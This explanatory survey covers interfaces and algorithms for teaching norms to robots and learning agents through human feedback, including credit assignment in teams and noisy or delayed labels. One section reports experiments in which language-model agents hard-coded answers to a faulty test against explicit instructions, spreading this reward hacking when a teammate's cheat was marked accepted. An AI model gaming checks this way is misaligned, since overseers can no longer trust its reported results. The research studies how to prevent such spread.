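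The simulated teacher's standard mattered much more than the mixture of reward and punishment. One teacher judged each move against ideal behaviour and added a penalty if the move immediately broke a rule. Far-sighted learners taught this way reached the goal and broke few rules. Another teacher judged each move against the learner's current policy and considered long-term consequences. Its far-sighted learners reached the goal but broke many rules, while its short-sighted learners behaved well but hardly ever reached the goal. Since human teachers drift between the two standards, the wording on the screen should keep them to the first. For example, "Is this acceptable here?" is better than "How is the robot doing?", which encourages teachers to compare the robot's behaviour with its past behaviour instead of a fixed standard.

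The interface can also let teachers comment on more than one action at a time. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), the same group let teachers say which rooms were acceptable to pass through, instead of commenting on each step inside a room, and the robot learned faster and performed better. Teachers can give still broader lessons in words. Researchers including Ho, Griffiths and Hadfield-Menell compared instructions with descriptions of what is valuable, and showed that the better choice depends on how much the learner will have to decide for itself. For example, the description "people coming out go first" is slower to turn into behaviour than the instruction "wait", but it applies to lifts as well as to the door where the teacher gave it.

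### Approving an action before it happens

All the feedback described so far could come after the robot had barged into somebody. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues argue in *From Evaluating to Teaching* that a teacher of social behaviour should be able to stop a bad action before it harms anyone. In their system, SPARC, the robot does nothing on its own at first. The teacher picks its actions from a tablet, and the robot learns from these choices and starts to propose actions itself. It carries out each proposal unless the teacher cancels it within a short delay.

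In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tried SPARC in two English primary schools. A small humanoid robot helped children aged 8 to 10 with a touchscreen game about food chains, in which they had to keep ten animals alive. The robot could choose among 655 actions, such as moving an animal towards its food or congratulating the child. One psychology student, who did not know how the learning worked, supervised the robot while it helped 25 children. Another 25 children then played with the trained robot acting alone, and 25 more played with a robot that gave no help during the game.

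After just over three hours of teaching, the robot timed each kind of action much as the student had, but used some kinds more or less often. Children discovered more correct pairings of animal and food with either helpful robot than with the passive one, but their scores on a knowledge test rose about equally in all three groups. The student could keep the robot's behaviour appropriate from the first child onwards, while it was still learning, which is the useful result for teaching manners.

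Senft and colleagues had expected the burden on the student teaching the robot to ease as the robot improved, with the student accepting more proposals and cancelling fewer, but all the counts stayed flat across the 25 sessions. The reasons are in the student's diary. In the third session the student was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". In the sixth, the student held proposals back to slow the game down. Much later, when the robot was easy to control, the student still tended to cancel proposals "even when they are valid". Senft and colleagues attribute this mainly to the robot proposing actions too often, which left too little time to consider each one.

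A cancellation therefore shows that the teacher didn't want this action now, but it is much weaker evidence that the action was wrong. A robot that treats every cancelled detour as forbidden would learn a norm nobody holds. Letting proposals go ahead by default causes the opposite error, because an inattentive teacher approves everything. The method is also limited when the robot must act quickly. *From Evaluating to Teaching* points out that a car that needs to brake for an obstacle may have no time to ask, and that braking for no reason is also dangerous.

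Two smaller functions of the tablet are worth copying. The student made a few mistakes and could delete mistaken examples from the learner's memory. The student also marked which features of the situation had mattered for each choice, which helped the robot learn from so few examples. At the door, tapping the colleague on the camera image would show the robot that the lesson is about the person and not the colour of the carpet.

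### Ratings, comparisons and free language

Comparisons have a technical advantage over scores when the teacher's standard changes, but people don't necessarily enjoy making them. Tarakli and Di Nuovo showed 138 people videos of a robot learning in one of three ways: a teacher scored its actions, a teacher chose between behaviours, or the robot downloaded the skill. People rated the scored robot as more responsive than the downloading one, and scoring as easier to use, even though it takes more work than a download. They rated choosing between behaviours about the same as downloading, so they may not have seen it as teaching. However, they only watched someone else teach, and people who had to make hundreds of comparisons themselves might answer differently.

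*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, measured workload more directly. Participants watched recordings of a robot at work and gave their preferences by filling in a questionnaire, comparing pairs, and commenting freely in speech or text. Free comments took roughly two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants found them less demanding, mentally and physically, and thought they had performed better. The time a format takes is evidently a poor measure of how tiring it is. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, and a language model had to turn them into something the robot could use. The model can misinterpret a comment without the teacher noticing, so the interface should display its interpretation ("the robot will let people out first at every door") and ask the teacher to confirm it.

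The wording of a question also affects the answer. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked whether particular actions were required there or, in another version, forbidden. People quickly recognised nearly all the actions required in a scene, but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions. For the detour, a button that says "Acceptable here?" fits the norm better than one that says "The robot should do this here", even if it takes a little longer to answer. The detour is permitted but not required, so a teacher asked what the robot "should" do would probably leave it out.

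Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, see promise in adding other kinds of feedback to comparisons, because each can supply what another lacks, but they also note that each kind may bring its own bias. Chat products add a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beneath each answer. A click takes a second while the user is already reading the answer, but the developer learns very little from it. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, rude, too long, or a refusal that the user didn't like, even if the refusal followed the norm perfectly. The kitchen study suggests that some users will click in the hope of changing the next answer. Users who don't click may be pleased, or may have closed the window. A short menu after a thumbs-down, with separate entries for "not helpful" and "not acceptable", would distinguish some of these cases, but fewer users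 would respond. Using the raw clicks as a training target also risks teaching the model to please users.

### Reading reactions from the face

People also react to a machine without pressing anything. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people's faces as they watched a learner perform a task badly, and trained a neural network to estimate from their expressions how good or bad each event was. The network could rank events by reward from recordings and improve the learner's policy from live reactions. It also transferred to a different setting, where it evaluated the movements of a robot arm.

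Cui and colleagues describe such feedback as placing no burden on the human, and it is true that nobody has to remember to press a button. It is also useful for teaching norms because it comes from the person affected. The colleague in the doorway grimaces whether or not a trained teacher is present.

A grimacing colleague may be reacting to a phone message rather than to the robot. Even a reaction that is clearly about the robot mixes surprise, amusement and annoyance, and an annoyed expression doesn't show whether the robot broke a rule or merely held somebody up. The viewers in the first experiment only had to watch the learner, so their faces were probably much easier to interpret than those of people walking to a meeting. Candon is more cautious in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, a Yale dissertation, and builds a model that learns from deliberate and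 involuntary feedback together. In an office, it would be sensible to use faces to select which encounters to ask the teacher about. If several people look startled at one door, the interface could show the teacher that clip and let the teacher decide what it means. The office would have to approve the camera first, since it would record people who never agreed to teach anything.

### Showing the teacher what the learner doesn't know

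Teachers adjust their guidance to what the learner shows them. MIT Media Lab's account of the kitchen studies recommends that the learner reveal its intentions, for instance by looking at the objects it is about to use. In one version, Sophie's gaze showed whether the learner was certain of its next step. CogSci Summaries reports that people then gave more guidance when the learner was uncertain and less when it was certain. This concentrates the teacher's effort where it should help most.

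If the amount of feedback depends on how uncertain a robot looks, a robot that is confidently wrong would receive the least help where it needs correcting. A designer has to add some checks that ignore confidence, such as asking about one in ten encounters at random.

A display can also suggest learning that isn't taking place. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared when each robot updated its knowledge with when the teacher could see a change. In some of the studies the robot learned nothing from the teaching, but its scripted movements, gaze and prompt responses convinced people that it was adapting. They exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing to help it, but this didn't affect its later behaviour. In the reverse case, a robot updates after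 every step but the teacher notices only once its behaviour has changed a lot. Either mismatch degrades the feedback, because teachers choose their next signal based on what they think the robot has learned.

In a thesis on children who teach robots, Tarakli (2026) found that deeper involvement made people feel more invested, but that whether they thought well of the robot depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour. An animated face that nods at every signal would be pleasant but misleading. A line of text that appears only when the model has changed, such as "detour at this door: now allowed", is duller but gives the teacher something to correct.

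### An interface for the doorway robot

Suppose an office manager will teach the delivery robot using a tablet that shows the robot's camera view. The robot recognises a person in a doorway about five seconds before reaching it. The numbers below are illustrative and should be adjusted in a trial.

| Moment | The tablet shows | The teacher can press | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds before the door | The planned action and the estimated chance that it is permissible | "Go ahead", "Wait" or "Detour" | The robot takes the chosen action and counts it as permissible here |
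| After the teacher changes the plan | "Why?" | "Not allowed", "Allowed, but there was something better", "Wrong moment" or "My mistake" | "Not allowed" marks the original plan as a violation; "something better" lowers its effectiveness; "wrong moment" changes neither; "my mistake" deletes the entry |
| Once the robot is through | A clip of the encounter | "Acceptable here?" (yes, no, can't tell) and "How well did it do the job?" (1 to 5) | Each answer updates its own model |
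| Friday afternoon | Every action the robot currently avoids, and where | "Correct" or "This is allowed" | The filter changes only where the teacher says so |

The buttons before the door let people give the kind of guidance that Sophie's teachers tried to send through the slider. The "Why?" menu addresses a problem from the school study, where most cancellations had little to do with right and wrong. The interface has separate channels for feedback on acceptability and effectiveness. The teacher can use the Friday list to release a detour that the filter has wrongly blocked.

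If the teacher presses nothing, the robot stops to one side of the door and its models don't change. This is safer than SPARC's default but slower, so after 30 approvals in a row for the same action at the same door, the robot may go ahead without asking. A teacher who objects to one such action in ten would approve 30 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Ten approvals would be too few, because the same teacher would approve ten in a row 35% of the time.

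At first, the teacher spends about six minutes a day giving feedback, or nine seconds on each of 40 encounters. Later, the robot asks only about encounters where its estimate lies between 10% and 90%, and about a random tenth of the rest. If four encounters a day are uncertain, the teacher answers about eight questions, which takes a little over a minute. A teacher who is tired of answering can also write a rule, such as "people coming out go first", and choose whether it applies to this door or to the whole floor. The tablet then shows the robot's interpretation of the rule for the teacher to confirm.

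On Monday the robot plans to push past an accountant with a cup of coffee. The manager presses "Wait" and then "Not allowed", and the tablet shows that pushing past at this door is now blocked. On Wednesday a trolley is close behind, so the robot can't wait. It plans the detour instead and shows a 60% chance that this is acceptable. The manager presses "Go ahead", and afterwards rates the trip as acceptable but gives it 2 out of 5 for the job. The low score teaches the robot only that the detour is slow.

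Before the tablet is used in the corridor, half a dozen colleagues should try it with a robot that follows a script, so that the designer knows which actions were violations and can compare the taps with them. Two mistakes are the most important to count. If people often choose "Not allowed" for a permissible plan, the menu is unclear or the proposals are coming too fast. If they answer "Acceptable here?" for the previous encounter while watching the next one, they are using the wrong button to steer the robot, and the tablet should hide that question until the robot is through the door.

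## Giving feedback to several learners at once

When the office buys a second delivery robot, the manager's feedback becomes harder to interpret. If the two robots produce a result together, the result doesn't show which of them was responsible. Because the robots work around each other, a change in one robot's habits may also change the best action for the other. A robot that can observe how people treat its teammate may also learn from that treatment, even if nobody intended it to.

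### Praise for a joint result

Suppose robots A and B reach the door together just as a colleague comes through. A pushes past, with an effectiveness of 10, and B waits, with an effectiveness of 6. If the manager subtracts 12 for a shove, the team's result, G, is 10 + 6 − 12 = 4. The manager finds this good on the whole and gives both robots a score of 4, which makes B more likely to wait but also makes A more likely to push.

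Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, point out that a shared reward misleads both good and bad team members. A bad member is rewarded along with the rest, so it has little incentive to change. Good members receive less than they would with a better teammate, so they keep trying to improve behaviour that was already fine.

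Over many trips, A could in principle learn that the team scores higher when A waits. But B is experimenting too. The team scores 12 if both robots wait, 4 if one pushes and −4 if both push, so a score of 4 can follow either choice by A. In a fleet of 20, one robot's choice would barely affect the total.

Rewarding each robot only for its own delivery removes this confusion but creates a worse incentive. A now earns 10 for pushing and B earns 6 for waiting, so both learn to push. In an example from Chaput and colleagues, two agents reach a narrow bridge at the same time and get stuck because neither will reduce its own reward by letting the other cross first.

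The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that working out which teammate deserves credit is a separate problem from working out which earlier action does. Giving a team feedback late raises both problems.

### Comparing the team with and without each member

A standard solution is the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that member:

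Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z is the situation and everyone's actions, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with member i removed. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called an early version the "wonderful life" reward, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

At the door, the team would have earned only 6 without A, from B's polite delivery, so A's difference reward is 4 − 6 = −2. Without B, the team would have earned 10 from A's delivery and lost 12 for the shove, for a total of −2, so B's difference reward is 4 − (−2) = 6.

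| What each robot receives | A, which pushes | B, which waits |
|---|---|---|
| The team's result | 4 | 4 |
| The effectiveness of its own delivery | 10 | 6 |
| The difference reward | −2 | 6 |

If A waits next time, its difference reward rises to 6, whatever B does. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the two properties that make this work. A member's reward rises when its action helps the team, and that reward depends as little as possible on what its teammates do.

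G(z₋ᵢ) is hard to find because nobody can observe what would have happened. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that the learner needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that it can reset and run again. The designer also has to choose a default action for the missing member. In the table, the missing robot stays at its charging point. If the default were to wait at the door, A would score −8 for pushing and 0 for waiting. The gap between the two actions would still be 8, but a detour, worth 3, would score 3 − 6 = −3 although it is acceptable. A negative difference reward therefore doesn't mean that an action broke the norm.

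The difference reward can also fail to penalize harm that several members cause together. Suppose three robots stop side by side in a corridor that any two of them would block, and the blockage lowers the team's reward by 6. Removing any one robot leaves the corridor blocked, so each robot's difference reward is 0, which doesn't encourage any of them to move. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles such cases by splitting the team's reward into parts, some of which arise only when a particular group acts together.

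*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) instead uses Shapley values to train teams made up of a planner and several workers, all of them language-model agents. To calculate these values, a program adds the members one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes to the team's result. In the corridor, the blockage begins when the second robot arrives. Each robot is second in a third of the orders, so each receives −2. The drawback is that the program needs a result, or an estimate of one, for many smaller teams that never existed.

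A human teacher can't rerun the corridor task without robot A, but many norms don't require it. The manager can see which robot committed a shove, for example, and so can judge each robot's conduct directly and keep the difference reward for the effectiveness channel. Feedback was even simpler for STAR's two Tetris agents, because they took turns and each signal could refer to a single move. Shared responsibility remains a problem for norms such as "don't block the corridor", where no single robot has done anything wrong.

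### Experiments with human teachers

Verma and Acar (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, studied human praise for a team of two learners. In their game, Space Cannons, each learner aims a cannon that fires continuously at descending spaceships. A ship takes 160 hits to destroy, which is almost impossible for one cannon alone. The reward depends on how evenly the two share the work:

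cooperation = 1 − |share₁ − share₂|

reward for learner i = cooperation × shareᵢ × 20

If each cannon lands 80 hits, the shares are 0.5 and each learner earns 10. If one lands 120 and the other 40, cooperation falls to 0.5 and they earn 7.5 and 2.5, so the busier cannon earns less than it would if they split the hits equally.

A volunteer watched the game and pressed a key whenever the cannons seemed to be cooperating, which added 1 to both learners' rewards. To reduce mistakes, Verma and Acar slowed the game down and slowed it further after the first key press. They also paused feedback for 1.5 seconds after each kill because the volunteer tended to hold the key too long. The volunteer gave feedback during the first 60 of 150 games. The researchers saved the learners after every ten of those games and trained each saved pair for the remaining games without feedback. Ten or 20 games of feedback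 made little difference compared with none. The learners began to improve with 30 games of feedback, and with 60 the average reward was almost twice the baseline.

This result comes from one volunteer, and the versions with more or less feedback all branched off from the same training session, so they are not independent trials. The game also already rewarded cooperation, as the praise did, so a norm that slows the task down would be a harder test. Giving both learners the same +1 was reasonable here because neither cannon can cooperate alone, but at the door it would reward A for pushing. The volunteer could only give praise and had no way to mark a bad move. Verma and Acar suggest adding negative feedback in future work.

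In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let people comment in ordinary language while three simulated chefs learned to make a salad in a version of the video game Overcooked. Training paused after every 5,000 practice games, at most five times, so that a person could watch a video of the team and comment. One comment was "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion". A language model identified which chef a comment was about, or whether it applied to all of them, and used a set of templates to turn it into an extra reward. For the onion comment, the red chef lost reward in proportion to its distance from the onion. The program then gave a comment more weight if the team's score on the original task had improved, and less if it hadn't.

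In a kitchen whose layout forced the chefs to cooperate, the full method earned an average of 102.7 points, compared with 68.7 without the adjustable weights and 45.3 when the program turned raw comments directly into rewards. The last gap probably reflects better credit assignment, but it also includes the benefit of the templates.

The same experiments are relevant to teammates that keep changing. Suppose robots A and B often meet at a narrow door from opposite sides. While B always gives way, the manager rightly praises A for driving straight through. If B then learns to drive straight through as well, A's habit causes a jam and the earlier praise is out of date, although neither A's behaviour nor the manager's standard has changed. In the experiments, when people commented only once, at the start of training, the chefs averaged 43.1 points, less than half of what they earned with repeated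 comments. Some of that difference must come from having more comments, but a team whose members are all learning clearly needs repeated feedback. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the effects of feedback to a whole team can be hard to foresee, and instead models how the members depend on one another in order to choose where to intervene.

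Wang and colleagues also simulated a bad teacher who kept saying there was "nothing to improve". The team of learners did only slightly worse than one with no feedback, because the program gave less weight to comments that didn't help. This protection would be harmful when the lesson is a norm. If the manager says "let people out first" and deliveries slow down, the program will treat good advice as bad and stop following it. A designer would have to judge comments about norms by a separate measure, such as the number of shoves.

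The researchers also tried replacing the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model from 2024. Its comments, such as "improve coordination", were too vague to help much. Current models may do better.

A teacher can also avoid the credit problem by judging one agent at a time. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes an orchard shared by four simulated agents, each with its own plot of apples. The 21 participants judged only whether the blue agent behaved "respectfully", and did not judge the three grey ones. The manager's tablet could work the same way, highlighting one robot in each clip.

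### One simulated teacher for each learner

Much of the research on feedback for teams involves no people, and the same is true of feedback research generally. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 that learn from preferences. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms with people other than themselves.

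In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each learner its own teacher. Each teacher compares two clips of the team and chooses the one in which its own learner did better, taking teamwork into account. The program fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices and adds the models together to get the team's reward. On three small cooperative games and a simulated phone factory, teams trained this way did about as well as teams trained on the true reward.

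Teams whose learners each had their own teacher also did better than teams with a single judge for everyone, but the comparison put the single judge at a disadvantage. All the teachers were hand-written rules, and whenever the individual teachers disagreed, the simulated judge of the whole team answered at random. Mu and colleagues meant this to imitate an overloaded person. A real manager who saw A shove somebody while B waited might find the clip hard to rate, but would be unlikely to answer at random. The method would also be tiring for people, because each round of feedback required 300 comparisons per learner, which would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

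For norms, a more serious problem is who gets a teacher. The mathematical guarantee assumes that a change one teacher prefers never harms the other learners more than it benefits that teacher's own learner. Suppose A's teacher cares only about speed and prefers pushing, which is worth 4 more than waiting, while the commotion at the door leaves B worse off by 1. The condition holds, the team's total rises by 3, and A learns to push. The total leaves out the colleague's spilled coffee because the colleague isn't on the team, so at least one teacher has to take bystanders into account.

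### Learning from public sanctions

If people scold one robot for pushing past them, other robots could learn from the scolding too, and a single incident might be enough to teach a whole fleet. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built groups of simulated agents that could observe every punishment in their group. All the punishments came from other agents, with no human teacher.

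Each agent trains a classifier, Ψ, which estimates the probability that the group would punish what another agent has been doing. The agent also receives a bonus or penalty for its own use of punishment:

+α, if it punishes and Ψ is at least 0.5

−β, if it punishes and Ψ is below 0.5

0, if it doesn't punish

Agents therefore come to punish the same things, and each learns to avoid whatever gets it punished. The classifier mainly makes enforcement consistent and doesn't directly stop an agent from breaking the norm.

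In one test, 16 agents grew berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it occupied. Everyone would gain by agreeing on a colour, but half the agents preferred red and half green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents could punish each other with a beam that froze its target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more points in total, even after these penalties. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from the punishments they witnessed did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those that could see every punishment.

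Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. The classifier learns whatever the group punishes, so it can make a pointless or unfair norm more stable. The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell, perhaps because agents had stopped breaking the norm and the classifier had no new examples of violations.

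The simulation treated every missed chance to punish as approval, but people in an office may stay silent even when they disapprove. If only one in ten people who get shoved complains, Ψ for a shove is about 0.1, and the classifier labels shoving as approved. A designer who wants to use public reactions would have to estimate how often people stay silent after a real violation. It would also be wise to drop the bonus for punishing, so that a delivery robot doesn't learn to discipline staff, and to use the classifier to filter the robot's own plans.

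### When one agent's cheating is accepted or rejected

Language-model agents can pick up norms without any training, by reading about how a teammate was treated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. An automatic check or an AI reviewer, again not a human, judged the agents.

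Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program fails. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the test and returning its expected answer, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In teams, agents could also read a file of their teammates' programs, most of them marked "accepted" or "rejected". The table gives results for the most-tested model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The results come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

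| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Acceptance had the strongest effect, but rejection did not bring cheating back down to its usual level. In other experiments, where the automatic check rejected the cheat, most agents copied it anyway. Vaid offers two explanations, which can both be true. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The file also shows agents how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes an otherwise impossible test, even when the cheat is marked as rejected.

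Warnings worked best before a cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents without labels, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds without warnings, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted them.

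The habit did not always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated in 39% of cases. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

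Robots that share a log could spread rude behavior in the same way. An entry that reads "pushed past, parcel on time, accepted" confirms the delivery, but another robot could take it as permission to push. The manager should therefore judge the robot's conduct before the entry reaches the rest of the fleet, and the log should record "delivered" and "acceptable" separately. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop them from spreading. A robot at the door probably has less incentive to push than the agents in these experiments had to cheat, though, because it can still deliver its parcel if it waits, whereas an honest agent had no way to pass the faulty test.

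## Handling random errors, delay and missing feedback

A manager who judges one robot at a time will still sometimes press the wrong button, react late or miss a shove. Enough feedback averages out random errors, which vary from one judgement to the next. Systematic errors do lasting harm because they recur in the same direction, so more feedback only makes the learner more confident in them.

*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists accuracy, availability, drift, bias, knowledge and delay among the ways human feedback varies. Several of these faults leave recognisable traces:

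| Fault | Trace in the data | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The teacher contradicts earlier answers, even on obvious cases | Each label flips with a fixed probability |
| Near-tie | The teacher contradicts earlier answers only on close cases | Errors become likelier as the options get closer |
| Reaction delay | Scores fit the previous action better than the current one | Each signal refers to an earlier moment |
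| Short-sighted judgement | Answers depend mostly on the end of a clip | Earlier steps count for less |
| Fatigue | Errors and gaps increase late in a session | The error rate rises with time |
| Missed violation | No signal follows a known violation | The teacher notices only a share of violations |

Deliberate silence and scores that depend on the learner's past behaviour can also look like noise, although neither is a mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that feedback may fade during training because the teacher is tired or because their standard has risen. A designer can check which by asking the teacher to score some of the morning's clips again in the afternoon. A tired teacher will contradict their earlier scores on obvious cases, whereas one whose standard has risen will give most clips lower scores.

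### Slips and near-ties

The simplest model flips every label with the same probability, ε. If the correct label is +1, the average label is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−1) = 1 − 2ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.3, the useful signal shrinks to 0.4 of its original size. Averaging n labels reduces their random scatter by a factor of √n, so the learner needs about 1 / 0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels to detect the same difference equally reliably. This factor is only about 1.6 at an error rate of 10% but reaches 25 at 40%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

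Experiments with simulated teachers fit the overall pattern. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a learner that received feedback at every step learned two tasks completely at the tested error rates below 50%, but failed at rates of 50% or more. Li, Das and Taylor found in *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) that Deep COACH could still learn to balance a pole with 40% of its labels wrong when it had unlimited feedback.

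Near-ties need a different model, because people rarely confuse a shove with a polite wait but often hesitate between two similar detours. The Boltzmann model makes the chance of an error depend on how close the options are:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × [r(A) − r(B)])

The constant β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. The teacher picks at random when β = 0 and almost never errs when β is very high. The Bradley-Terry formula is the case where β = 1. At that value, the teacher wrongly prefers the detour to waiting about 5% of the time, but picks the worse of two detours worth 3 and 2.5 about 38% of the time.

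Errors in choosing between two almost equally good options do little harm to the task. They also help the learner a little, because the rate of disagreement indicates how far apart the options are. Such errors matter more for a norm, because one of two similar actions can be acceptable and the other not, such as passing close to a colleague and brushing against their arm.

Slips on obvious cases do more harm to a reward model trained on comparisons than slips on close ones, because unexpected answers change its scores the most. If the model already scores waiting 6 points above pushing, one slip in favour of pushing moves the scores by 99.8% of the maximum step, compared with 62% for the wrong choice between the two detours.

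*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such errors on a simulated robot arm trained to press a button, using an existing method that learns from comparisons. The arm succeeded in 16.0% of trials when 10% of the labels were flipped and in 2.3% when 15% were flipped, compared with 100% when it was trained on the true reward. A neural network can fit individual wrong labels, and training then pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. The averaging argument, by which 10% errors should require only 1.6 times as many labels, doesn't account for this because it assumes that many labels for the same thing are averaged.

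### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Researchers needed a standard way to test methods against such faults. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, provided one for learning from comparisons, with simulated teachers that each have a single fault:

| Simulated teacher | How it judges two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 |
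| Mistake | Gives the Oracle's answer, flipped 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every later step in the clip |

The Myopic teacher gives a shove ten steps before the end of a clip 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its full weight, and a shove at the start of a 25-step clip only 8%. A manager who judged this way would forgive a shove followed by a tidy delivery. The designer can prevent this by ending the clip at the door.

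Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which can give wrong answers. On the hardest walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, which had to choose a winner every time. This supports offering a "can't tell" answer, as the manager's tablet does. Discarding a pair also keeps the robot from earning credit for the milder of two violations, although the robot doesn't learn that both were wrong.

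Lee and colleagues also tested Christiano and colleagues' earlier safeguard against random answers, which amounts to training the reward model towards 95% confidence in each choice instead of 100%. They found that it barely helped against the Mistake teacher.

### When the teacher misses violations

If the robot adds all its feedback into one total, every missed violation counts as permission. Suppose the manager subtracts 5 for pushing past but notices only a share q of the shoves. Pushing is then worth 10 − 5q on average, and waiting is worth 6. The robot waits only if

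10 − 5q < 6, so q > 0.8

The manager has to punish more than 80% of shoves. One who notices half of them needs a penalty above 8.

Mistaken punishments also reduce this margin. If the manager punishes a share f of polite waits by mistake, the condition becomes q − f > 0.8. A manager who sees everything but presses the wrong button 10% of the time has q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so pushing and waiting are both worth 5.5 on average. The penalty of 5, which looked sufficient, therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer waiting.

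A larger penalty makes up for missed violations only if the misses are spread evenly. If no camera covers the back door, q is zero there, and a robot that can tell the doors apart will learn to push at the back door. A separate permissibility channel can treat an unjudged encounter as missing data instead of approval. Missing judgments then slow learning without reversing it, but the robot still has no direct evidence about the back door.

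Random checks help because the chance of review then doesn't depend on where an encounter happened or what the robot did. If the manager reviews a random tenth of all encounters and the robot shoves one person a day, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that the manager will review at least one shove within 20 working days. That is enough to discover a habit but too slow to teach a new robot, which needs closer supervision at first.

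### Matching late feedback to the right action

People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot acted so quickly that it made 6 to 24 more choices before a signal arrived. Their version of COACH therefore applied each signal to the action taken six steps earlier.

TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions. Knox and Stone describe how it weights each action using an estimated distribution of the teacher's delay. In the TurtleBot comparison, TAMER treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the delivery robot pushes past a colleague, starts down the corridor, and receives a "bad" half a second later. Between 0.8 and 0.2 seconds before the signal, the robot spent half the time pushing and half driving, so each action gets half the blame, whereas without the correction driving would get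 all of it.

The robot also drives down the corridor after waiting politely, so later praise can cancel the blame misplaced on driving. This works only if the harmless action sometimes occurs without the violation. If a robot apologises immediately after every shove, and at no other time, it will keep assigning part of the blame for the shove to the apology, even with more feedback of the same kind.

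The designer can avoid the problem by making clear which action the teacher is judging. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) showed volunteers videos in which Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond. A robot can't freeze in a busy doorway, but the manager can later judge the shove and the apology as separate clips. Language models rarely have this problem when a person rates a single finished answer.

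Reading the teacher's brain activity could shorten the delay. According to Poole and Lee, the brain's response to an observed error has a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive peak after 200 to 500 milliseconds. But a program has to pick out that response from other brain activity, and its mistakes add wrong labels.

### Weighing labels by the teacher's consistency

Once the learner knows which action a label refers to, it has to decide how much to trust it. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, which uses a single number for this, the teacher's consistency C. This is the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

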